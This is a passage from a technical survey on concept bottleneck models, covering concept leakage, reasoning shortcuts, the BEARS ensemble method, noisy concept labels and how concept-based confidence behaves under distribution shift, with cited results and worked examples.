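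Even perfect concept calibration does not rule out leakage. Suppose the wing were yellow in 97% of the photographs of species A and 93% of those of species B. A network that recognised the species could output a yellow-wing probability of 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B. These probabilities would be calibrated, but the head could still infer the species from them.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. For concept $i$, let $c_i$ be the true value, $\hat{c}_i$ the predicted one and $y$ the label. The concepts-task leakage score is

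$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the warbler example, the score is 1 because the true concept carries no information about the species and the predicted concept determines it. A similar score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

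To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced all predicted concepts with their true values and compared the head's accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts. A head that depends on leaked information is less accurate in this test. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this accuracy gap and the CTL score ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on images of simple 3D shapes.

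Accuracy alone can fail to reveal the problem. Two models for the 3D shapes predicted practically every concept and label correctly. When given the true concepts, one showed no shortfall, but the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, fell short by 67 percentage points.

Parisini and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it. The warbler example shows why, since a steeper head can use an even smaller difference between outputs. They also found more leakage when the concepts were insufficient to determine the label, when the head was too simple for the task, and when the concepts were logits instead of probabilities.

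### What hard bottlenecks cost

A hard bottleneck rounds each concept probability to 0 or 1, so 0.97 and 0.93 both become 1. If the concept predictor also learns from concept labels alone, the label loss cannot affect its output. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models. In the warbler example, label accuracy returns to 50%.

How much accuracy a hard model loses on real data depends on how much information the concepts contain about the label. Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true concept values, and with all concepts it reached almost 100% accuracy on both the bird photographs and skin lesions. When they removed a substantial share of the concepts, accuracy fell to 83.6% on the birds and 84.0% on the lesions. A hard model cannot be expected to exceed these lower accuracies with the same concepts missing, but a soft model can through leakage.

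The 100% figure for birds is misleading because all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found that they agreed for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some attributes were hidden, some differed between males and females, and some annotations were wrong. The best classifier trained on the individual annotations identified only 37.5% of the birds. The annotations are too noisy for this to be a strict limit, but CBMs that identify more than 70% must be using other information.

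Rounding concept scores to zero or one does not remove the information they carry about the class. A network can recognise the species and then output the zeros and ones that belong to it, whether or not the attributes are visible. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this in a model with concept embeddings by blurring the body part that each concept describes. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random region. A model may therefore report "yellow wing, 0.95" for a bird whose wing is out of sight.

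In a network that sees only small patches of the image, joint training raised the species accuracy obtainable using the concept scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Right label, wrong concept

Leakage adds information to a concept, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the network gives the concept a different meaning that leads to the same label. Researchers have studied reasoning shortcuts mainly in neuro-symbolic models, where a network detects concepts and fixed logical rules derive the label from them. These models usually learn from labels alone, without concept labels.

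*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the fault with a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light always reaches the right decision, so the training loss does not penalize the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts under other rules. For example, an emergency vehicle that may pass red lights would drive on towards the pedestrian.

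The network also tends to report the wrong concept with near certainty. Let $p$ and $r$ be the probabilities it gives to "pedestrian" and "red light". If the model treats the concepts as independent, the probability of "stop" is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

Suppose the image shows a pedestrian, but the network cannot tell whether it shows a pedestrian or a red light. If the network treats the concepts as independent and sets $p = r = 0.5$, the probability of "stop" is only 0.75, although stopping is certainly right. Training raises it to 1, which requires $p = 1$ or $r = 1$, so minimizing the label loss makes the network certain of a concept without evidence. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that independent concepts prevent a model from expressing uncertainty over certain combinations. A joint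 distribution can avoid this problem by giving a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only", which leaves each concept at 0.5 and "stop" at 1.

### BEARS

Marconato and colleagues do not try to prevent the shortcuts. Their method, BEARS, aims to lower the model's confidence in the concepts that shortcuts affect. They set three requirements:

- **Calibration:** confidence should be high for concepts that the labels and rules pin down, and low for those they leave ambiguous.
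- **Performance:** label accuracy should stay high.
- **Cost:** the method should not need expensive concept labels.

BEARS meets the last requirement by training an ensemble of concept predictors, one after another, on the ordinary labels. Let $p_t(c \mid x)$ be the distribution over concepts that member $t$ gives for image $x$. Training maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

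The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards a member for giving different concepts from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards it for being less certain. One member might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each of these two concepts a probability of 0.5, but both members recognise a green light, so confidence in that concept stays high. An ordinary ensemble lacks the term that rewards disagreement about concepts, so all its members can learn the same shortcut.

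Marconato and colleagues used four datasets. In two of them, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, the model sees two handwritten digits and is trained only on their sum, using a restricted set of pairs. If 3 and 4 appear only together, a network can read each as the other and still get 7. The training data determine the correct reading of only the digit 0 in MNIST-Half, and of no digits in MNIST-Even-Odd. In the Kandinsky dataset, the model predicts whether a picture of coloured shapes follows the same rule as two others. BDD-OIA consists of dashcam images, for which the model predicts whether it is safe to go forward, stop, or turn left or right.

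They tested three neuro-symbolic architectures on MNIST-Half. The Laplace approximation in the table averages predictions over small variations of the trained weights.

| Architecture | Method | Label ECE | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | No change | 2% | 69% |
| | Laplace approximation | 6% | 65% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 1% | 64% |
| | BEARS | 9% | 37% |
| Semantic Loss | No change | 1% | 71% |
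| | Laplace approximation | 6% | 59% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 1% | 64% |
| | BEARS | 1% | 38% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | No change | 2% | 70% |
| | Laplace approximation | 14% | 55% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 1% | 69% |
| | BEARS | 6% | 36% |

In the unchanged models, the label probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, but the concept probabilities were off by about 70 points. Concept accuracy was about 43%, so average overconfidence could be at most 57 points. The ECE and accuracy figures evidently rest on different calculations, which makes the fall in concept ECE with BEARS better evidence than its exact level. BEARS roughly halved concept ECE in all three architectures but raised label ECE in two.

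On the dashcam images, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, because it guarantees that decisions obey the safety rules. The best alternative was a probabilistic CBM, which outputs a distribution for each concept.

| Concepts | DeepProbLog | With probabilistic CBM | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jointly | 84% | 68% | 58% |
| Relevant to going forward or stopping | 75% | 26% | 14% |
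| Relevant to turning right | 79% | 26% | 10% |
| Relevant to turning left | 59% | 11% | 2% |

The lower confidence also helps people decide which concepts to label. On the Kandinsky data, labelling the 50 objects about which BEARS was least certain raised concept accuracy above 90%. Labelling 50 objects chosen at random, or by the unchanged model's uncertainty, left it at about 75%. An ensemble of 5 to 10 members was enough in these experiments, but training time grows in proportion to the ensemble's size.

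A model can be highly uncertain and still be miscalibrated. Suppose only 10% of the images that require a stop show a pedestrian, and the rest show a red light. An ensemble that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 for all of these images is uncertain, but it overstates the chance of a pedestrian by 40 percentage points. Without concept labels, there is no way to find out that the correct probability is 0.1. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) likewise sets equal probability as the target for all concepts that the data cannot separate.

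Later work offers other ways to express this uncertainty. Besides ensembles, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* lists richer joint distributions over concepts and a penalty that pulls the concept probabilities towards equality. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a richer joint distribution that does not assume concepts are independent.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory of these shortcuts from models with fixed rules to models that learn their label head. A learned head gives the network more freedom because it can adapt to a changed concept. For example, if the output for "pedestrian" is high exactly when no pedestrian is present, the head can reverse the sign of its weight. They report that existing methods often fail to learn the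 right concepts, even when combined with several remedies.

### Swapping the parts of trained models

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) start from the premise that a CBM can have well-calibrated label confidence and still give unreliable concepts. They train several CBMs separately, combine the concept predictor of one with the head of another, and measure how much accuracy drops. A head that has adapted to the particular way its own concept predictor encodes concepts should fail with another predictor.

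One experiment on synthetic images of coloured shapes varied the weight of the concept loss in joint training. Concept agreement is the share of predicted concepts that match the true ones.

| Weight of concept loss | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another head | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

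With the smallest weight, the concept predictions were barely better than chance, and the swapped models did no better than chance on the five classes. Training each concept predictor with five heads at once makes a private code less useful. At a weight of 0.1, this training raised the swapped models' accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%.

On the bird photographs, with a weight of 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and all 112 concepts passed the researchers' reliability test. However, the swap test cannot detect an error that all the models share. If every concept predictor infers wing colour from the species, the heads remain interchangeable. The results of Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this happens on these same photographs.

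Individual predictions can also be unreliable even when the averages look good. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five concept predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their average is 0.52, but someone using only one of the models would most likely have seen a value close to 0 or 1. The model then mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report no ECE for labels or concepts, so their study does not directly test the claim about calibration. In the BEARS experiments, which do test it directly, label ECE was 1 to 2% and concept ECE was about 70%.

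### Wrong concept labels

Concept labels in the training data can also be wrong. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each label with a fixed probability and measured accuracy on the bird photographs.

| Flipped labels | Independent training: concepts | Independent training: species | Joint training: concepts | Joint training: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
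| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

Independent training kept the concepts fairly accurate, but species accuracy fell sharply. Joint training kept species accuracy higher but made the concepts less accurate. With 40% of the labels flipped, the jointly trained model still identified half the birds from concepts that were barely better than chance, so the concept values must have carried other information about the species.

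The damage was uneven across concepts, which the average does not show. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With independent training and 40% noise, their accuracy was 39.6%, while the others stayed at 98.6%. Interventions could not undo the harm, because the head had also learned from wrong labels. Even after Park and colleagues corrected every concept, species accuracy was only 53.1%.

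They did not measure calibration, and they list well-calibrated uncertainty among the assumptions of their remedy, which asks people to correct the least certain concepts. Some of the effect on calibration can be worked out. If a concept is truly present with probability $q$ and a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded label says "present" with probability

$$q' = \gamma + (1 - 2\gamma)\,q$$

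If 20% of the recorded concept labels are wrong, a model calibrated to those labels gives a probability of 0.8 to a concept that is certainly present and 0.2 to one that is certainly absent, so it is underconfident about the real concepts. Testing it on labels with the same errors would show no calibration error. A network that memorises the wrong labels could instead become overconfident, and clean labels are needed to tell which has happened.

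### What the remedies repair

Recalibration, additional concept labels and side channels address different faults. A side channel is an extra path from the image to the head that explicitly carries information the concepts don't capture.

| Fault | Recalibrating the concepts | More concept labels | Side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept probabilities too high or too low | Repairs the average error | Unreliable | No effect |
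| Leakage | Usually remains | Less leakage | Less reason to leak |
| Reasoning shortcut | Removes false certainty, but not the confusion | Repairs it | No effect |
| Wrong concept labels | Works only with clean labels | Works only with clean labels | No effect |

Recalibration on held-out concept labels would help most when a shortcut makes a model falsely certain. Suppose a model reports "red light" with a probability of 0.99 whenever a pedestrian or a red light is present, and 10% of these images show a red light. A correction with an offset, such as Platt scaling, can lower the 0.99 to 0.10. BEARS could not do this without concept labels. But the corrected probability still would not distinguish the images that show a red light from those that don't. The rules should also keep using the original values, because using the corrected ones as if the concepts were independent would lower the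 confidence in "stop", as the formula above shows. Marconato and colleagues did not include such recalibration in their comparison.

Temperature scaling does little against leakage because it keeps 0.97 above 0.93, so a refitted head can still separate the two species. A step function fitted on enough labels would set both values to 0.95 and remove the leak, but the model would lose the label accuracy that depended on the leaked information.

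More concept labels can prevent reasoning shortcuts. For example, a few labelled pedestrians can teach a network not to classify them as red lights. Marconato and colleagues regard adding labels as the only dependable cure, though labelling is expensive. Whether more labels improve calibration is less certain. *Concepts Worth Having* compares ordinary CBMs trained on 340 concept-labelled images with ones trained on fully labelled training sets, using a calibration measure that needs no bins. The calibration error on the bird dataset was 0.32 in both cases, and on three other datasets it changed by at most 0.01. The hybrid model VH-CBM reached 0.02 on the bird dataset with the same 340 images. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its labelled examples, to the features of a pretrained network. The improvement therefore seems to come more from how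 the model uses the labels than from how many there are.

A side channel can supply the information whose absence from the concepts encourages leakage. In the warbler example, it could carry the shape of the bill, so the "yellow wing" output could stay at 0.95. But joint training does not force the network to use the channel this way. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that depends on three independent concepts, labelled two of them and left one extra output free for the third. The free output did not consistently learn the missing concept, and information still leaked between the outputs. Training the concept predictor on concept labels alone and passing only zeros and ones to the label predictor would keep the label loss from altering the concepts.

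Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts and becomes equivalent to an ordinary network. The label's confidence could then be perfectly calibrated even though the concepts displayed beside it had almost no influence on it. Training another head on the concepts alone and showing its confidence next to the model's would let users see how much the channel contributes.

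## What happens to concept-based confidence under distribution shift?

Human-readable concepts might be less affected by a change of background or camera than a network's raw features. A zebra is striped both on grassland and in a zoo, so if the label head of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) relies on "striped", it should work in both places, whereas an ordinary network may have learned to rely on the grass. The label head's confidence could benefit too, because a head that is calibrated for every combination of concept outputs stays calibrated on new images as long as the label frequencies for each combination don't change.

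### When concepts should carry over

*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) compares two linear classifiers. One uses all the numbers that a pretrained network such as CLIP computes for an image, and the other uses only concept scores derived from those numbers. Suppose there are 512 numbers and 50 concept scores, and the true rule depends only on the concepts. Without noise, 50 varied images are enough to find the concept model's weights, while the ordinary classifier needs 512. But if part of the true rule lies outside the concepts, the concept model cannot learn that part, however many images it is trained on.

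Their theorem expresses this trade-off for $n$ training images, with $n$ smaller than $d$. Let $R$ be the expected squared error and $\varepsilon$ the squared size of the part of the true weights that the concepts cannot represent:

$$R_{\text{concept}} = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_{\text{ordinary}} + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

With 100 images and the sizes above, this gives $0.82\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.35\,\varepsilon$. The concept model therefore does better only if $\varepsilon$ is less than about half the ordinary classifier's error. The formula describes projecting the ordinary classifier's weights onto the concepts. A real CBM fits new weights to the concept scores and can gain more, as the 50-image example shows.

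That theorem assumes that training and test images come from the same source. The relevant result for distribution shift concerns misleading backgrounds. If most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats indoors, the background biases the weight of any concept whose direction in the network's feature space is not at right angles to the direction for "outdoors". The direction for "floppy ears" might be close to a right angle, but the one for "on a lead" probably would not be.

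Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar report that CBMs outperformed the plain features, particularly with little data, on CIFAR-10 and on MetaShift, where the settings of the photographs change between training and test. Their theory concerns squared error and their experiments measure predictive performance, so neither shows which model has better-calibrated confidence.

TravelingBirds is another test of the idea. Koh and colleagues made it by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species has one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that standard CBMs were more accurate on the new backgrounds than a model that also lets other image information reach the label head. With only a quarter of the concept groups, the standard CBMs were less accurate than that model. This fits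 the theory, in which a bottleneck helps only if the concepts are sufficient for the task.

### Three places where shift can enter

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a CBM can fail on new images. The concept detector may stop working, the relation between concepts and label may change, or the concepts may no longer contain enough information to determine the label.

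The warbler model from earlier shows how each failure affects the final confidence. Its head computes the logit $6(c_1 + c_2) - 9$, where $c_1$ is the probability of a yellow wing and $c_2$ is the probability of a yellow breast. For a photograph of a yellow bird, the detector outputs 0.95 for both concepts, so the model predicts "warbler" with confidence 0.92. Suppose 92% of such birds in the original source are warblers.

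| Situation | Concept outputs | Prediction and confidence | Share of such birds that are warblers | Warbler probability after a person confirms both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 0.95, 0.95 | Warbler, 0.92 | 92% | 0.95 |
| New camera dulls yellow | 0.60, 0.60 | Other bird, 0.86 | 92% | 0.95 |
| New region where most yellow birds are finches | 0.95, 0.95 | Warbler, 0.92 | 10% | 0.95 |
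| New region with equal numbers of yellow finches and warblers | 0.95, 0.95 | Warbler, 0.92 | 50% | 0.95 |

With the new camera, the rule still holds but the detector fails, so confirming the concepts corrects the prediction. In the region with mostly finches, the detector is right but the rule is out of date, so confirming the concepts makes the model more confident in the wrong species. Someone has to refit the head to fix this. In the last region, a refitted head could give a calibrated probability of 0.5, but only a new concept, such as the shape of the bill, could separate the two species.

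He, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a medical example of a failing detector in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*. They trained CBMs to sort white blood cells into five types on a dataset in which the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, is mostly blue. In another dataset, it is pink. A 34-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 37.4% on the pink cells, while that of an older network, VGG16, fell from 99.7% to 75.1%. The ResNet did even worse on the new cells, at 16.7%, when it was trained with additional clinical knowledge. The researchers measured accuracy and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, but not calibration.

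### Why correcting concepts can stop helping

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that when a CBM's concept detector fails, corrections from a person who can still recognise the concepts often do not fix the prediction if the model passes additional information to the label head.

Concept embedding models are a common example. For each concept $i$, they compute two lists of numbers from the image $x$, one for when the concept is present, $c_i^+(x)$, and one for when it is absent, $c_i^-(x)$. The head receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's probability $p_i$:

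$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\,c_i^+(x) + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-(x)$$

A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers, which can carry information that the concepts leave out. With a quarter of the bird concept groups, a concept embedding model correctly classified 74.4% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 56.5% for a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM).

Confirming a concept sets $p_i$ to 1, so the head receives $c_i^+(x)$, which still depends on the image. If noise has distorted the image, the head may receive values unlike any in its training, even when a person has supplied every concept correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A standard CBM avoids it because confirmation replaces the concept's output with a constant, so once a person has supplied all the concepts, the head receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one.

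Suppose the warbler model adds a term for other image information to its logit. This term is about +1 on ordinary photographs of warblers but −5 on a noisy one. After a person confirms both concepts on the noisy photograph, the logit is 3 − 5 = −2, so the model predicts "other bird" with confidence 0.88 even though the concepts are correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect using bird photographs in which random noise changed as many as 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. The table shows label accuracy.

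| Model | Clean, no concepts supplied | Clean, all supplied | Noisy, no concepts supplied | Noisy, all supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

The clearest comparison is between the two post-hoc models, because they differ mainly in the side channel. On clean images, the side channel raised accuracy both with and without human help. On noisy images, it lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points after people had supplied all the concepts. The 98% for the standard CBM makes it look better than it is, because these concept labels are assigned by species, so supplying all 112 nearly identifies the species.

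### Closing the leak when a concept is uncertain

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM, which tries to use the additional information only on familiar images. It gives each concept a fixed list of numbers, $\bar{c}_i$, that is the same for every image, and adds an image-specific part, $r_i(x)$:

$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \bigl(1 - H(p_i)\bigr)\,r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the prediction is certain. A probability of 0.95 lets through 71% of the image-specific part, but a probability of 0.6 lets through only 3%. The design relies on the finding that concept predictions tended to be less certain on noisy images.

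In the warbler example, a multiplier of 0.03 would shrink the harmful term from −5 to −0.15, and confirming both concepts would give a warbler probability of 0.95. But if the detector still output 0.95 for the noisy image, the term would be −3.6 and the warbler probability only 0.37. The protection therefore fails on unfamiliar images that still produce confident concept predictions.

Training also prepares the head to work without the image-specific part. One loss term makes it predict the label from the fixed lists and true concepts alone, and training randomly removes image-specific parts. At inference, the model averages 50 predictions with different parts removed.

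MixCEM matched the ordinary concept embedding model on clean bird photographs with a quarter of the concept groups (74.5% against 74.4%). On noisy animal photographs with only nine concepts, its accuracy after interventions was up to 48 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's, and up to 41 points higher than that of a version trained specifically for interventions. MixCEM also had an advantage when images were blurred, reduced in resolution, rotated or rescaled.

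In another test, models learned to judge the sum of eleven handwritten digits and then classified photographs of house numbers. With all concepts supplied, MixCEM's area under the ROC curve was about 31 points higher than the ordinary embedding model's, but only 3 points higher than a probabilistic CBM's, which uses fixed concept representations during interventions.

Without human help, the improvement was much smaller. When noise affected 5% of the bird images' pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for the ordinary embedding model. Interventions also only help if a person can still recognise the concepts in the degraded image.

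Concept calibration matters directly in this design because the concept probabilities control how much image-specific information leaks through. After training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues apply Platt scaling to the concept predictions, using ordinary validation images. If the scaling halves a concept's logit, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the share of image-specific information that gets through falls from 92% to 56%. The correction improved label accuracy on noisy images in the two tasks with reduced concept sets but lowered it on a face dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also measured how well concept scores rank images, but not the calibration of concepts or labels.

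### Adapting the bottleneck to new images

Choi and colleagues' method, CONDA, uses unlabelled images from the new source to adapt a CBM without human corrections. The underlying network stays fixed, and each step addresses one of the three failures:

1. To repair the concept detector, CONDA adjusts the concept directions so that the new images' concept scores resemble those of the same class in the original source. It minimises the logarithm of an image's distance to its own class divided by its average distance to the other classes.
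2. To update the relation between concepts and label, it retrains the linear label head.
3. To extend the concept set, it learns additional concept directions and a second head, whose logits it adds to those of the first.

All three steps need a class for each image, so CONDA makes provisional labels. It gets two predictions from the same pretrained network, one by matching the image to class names and the other from a linear classifier trained on the source data. It then uses the prediction with the higher confidence. When the two disagree, CONDA can therefore choose an overconfident predictor's label more often than that predictor's accuracy justifies.

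The table shows accuracy on the new source, averaged over classes. The CIFAR images are artificially corrupted, Waterbirds changes the backgrounds behind the birds, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a new hospital. PCBM and the label-free CBM are post-hoc designs described earlier, and the "learned" model finds its concept directions by optimising accuracy.

| Dataset | Class names | Linear classifier | PCBM, before → after | Learned concepts, before → after | Label-free CBM, before → after |
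|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6 → 84.4% | 89.8 → 85.1% | 81.2 → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5 → 53.9% | 72.3 → 70.8% | 52.2 → 54.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0 → 60.7% | 45.0 → 61.1% | 46.2 → 62.7% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5 → 93.7% | 90.5 → 93.8% | 83.7 → 93.9% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7 → 91.2% | 95.0 → 92.5% | 91.8 → 93.2% |

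Before adaptation, the concept models had no consistent advantage over the linear classifier. All three did better than it on MetaShift and worse on Waterbirds, where PCBM had reached 97.8% on the original source data.

CONDA improved 12 of the 15 results, by almost 29 points in the best case. It worsened the other three, and in each of those the unadapted CBM was more accurate than both of the predictors that supply the provisional labels. In the 12 improved cases, at least one of those predictors was more accurate than the CBM. CONDA thus seems to work largely by transferring what a more accurate classifier has learned.

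The most useful step also depended on the type of shift. Adjusting the concept directions helped most on corrupted images, and retraining the head helped most when backgrounds changed. In some tests, a single step did better than all three together.

Choi and colleagues measured only accuracy, and CONDA could affect confidence differently from accuracy. The head learns to reproduce the provisional labels, so at best its confidence matches how often it agrees with them. If those labels were right 60% of the time and the head reproduced them with 95% confidence, it would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. Testing whether CONDA has this effect would require true labels.

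He and colleagues use a simpler correction that needs a few labelled images per class but no retraining. It sets a concept to zero when its output has become unreliable for more than half the classes, and doubles certain other concepts whose output has changed. With four images per class, this raised the ResNet's accuracy on the pink-stained cells from 37.4% to 55.0%. Fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 75.7%, but lowered accuracy on the original cells from 99.8% to 63.0%. The simpler correction did not change accuracy on the original cells.

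Doubling a concept output also changes the label's confidence. In the warbler model with the new camera, doubling both concept outputs from 0.60 to 1.2 gives a warbler probability of 0.996, higher than the 0.95 that the head gives when both concepts are certain. The predicted species is right, but no possible concept probabilities would produce that confidence.

### Robustness to geometric and semantic changes

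Earlier studies disagreed about whether a concept bottleneck makes predictions more stable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that this is because the studies tested different kinds of change. They use an image generator with its own concept layer to produce two kinds separately. They make geometric changes by adding noise to the generator's input, which varies the image gradually, and semantic changes by switching a chosen number of concepts on or off and regenerating the image.

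One study compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) built on the same network, using only images on which the two initially agreed. On birds, the CBM changed its prediction more often at every strength of both kinds of change, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was statistically significant only when five of the 15 concepts had been switched. On RIVAL10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, both models almost never changed their predictions.

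The distance by which the CBM's concept scores moved explained its instability better than the number of concepts that changed. The number explained it poorly because a change in a concept that the head does not use has no effect on the label.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated robustness guarantees with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer. A larger majority guarantees that the answer will stay the same under larger changes to the input. Which model had the stronger guarantee depended on the task, including how similar the classes were and how many concepts the model used.

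A classifier can be right to change its prediction in these tests. If the generator changes five attributes of a bird, the new image may well show another species, and keeping the original answer would then be wrong. The study compares each new prediction with the models' original shared prediction, not with a true label for the new image. It also doesn't measure calibration. A model's confidence could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class, and the prediction would still count as stable.

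### A shift in the data that teach the concepts

A post-hoc CBM can suffer from shift even if the images in use match those that trained its label head, because it often learns its concepts from a separate collection. It might learn "striped" from pictures of fabric, for example, and then look for stripes on animals. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, bound the resulting concept error, using a theorem from research on adapting models to new data:

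$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $J_{\text{aux}}$ and $J_{\text{task}}$ are the average absolute errors of the concept predictions on the separate collection and on the task images. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is small if one rule can recognise the concepts in both collections. The important term is $\hat{d}$, which measures how different the collections are. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to predict which collection an image came from. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, then $\hat{d} \approx 2(1-2e)$.

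If the classifier does no better than chance, $\hat{d}$ is zero and the bound adds no penalty for the shift. At an error rate of 25%, the penalty is 0.5. If the classifier separates the collections perfectly, the penalty is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because the absolute error of a concept probability can never exceed 1. The measure still ranked collections well, with a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy across four versions of a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. Computing it requires no concept labels for the task images.

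In the same dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one concept detector on images of single shapes, like those in the task, and another on visually different images of the same concepts. They then tested each detector with a head trained on its outputs and with an ideal head that applies the correct rule to the concepts.

| Detector trained on | Concept accuracy on its own kind of images | Concept accuracy on task images | Label accuracy, trained head | Label accuracy, ideal head |
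|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The concept scores had lost much of their meaning, but this was apparent only with the ideal head. The trained head had learned to use the faulty scores, so its results showed no sign of the problem.

Even random directions can serve as "concepts". When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose as they used more directions, until it was close to that of a model without a bottleneck. CBMs with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random directions.

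Random scores work because a head can use them to recover the original features. Suppose a network computes two features, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the bottleneck outputs the meaningless scores $a_1 + a_2 = 4$ and $a_1 - 2a_2 = 1$. Subtracting the second score from the first and dividing by 3 gives $a_2$, and subtracting $a_2$ from the first score gives $a_1$. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a larger network's features can also be recovered exactly if they lie in a flat space with no more dimensions than there are scores.

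Their experiments measured accuracy and the match between learned and true concepts, not calibration, but the proof also applies to confidence. If the head reconstructs the features exactly and then applies the original classifier, every label probability stays the same. The model with random concepts would then be calibrated exactly as well as the ordinary network on both familiar and shifted images, so such a bottleneck offers no protection against shift.

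The choice of images also affects methods that use concepts only to explain a trained network. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, show that a concept's estimated importance to the same network can vary with the images used. Their method gives less weight to concepts the network hardly represents by accounting for uncertainty in the concept scores, which is uncertainty about the explanation rather than the label.

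### Detecting a shift and naming it

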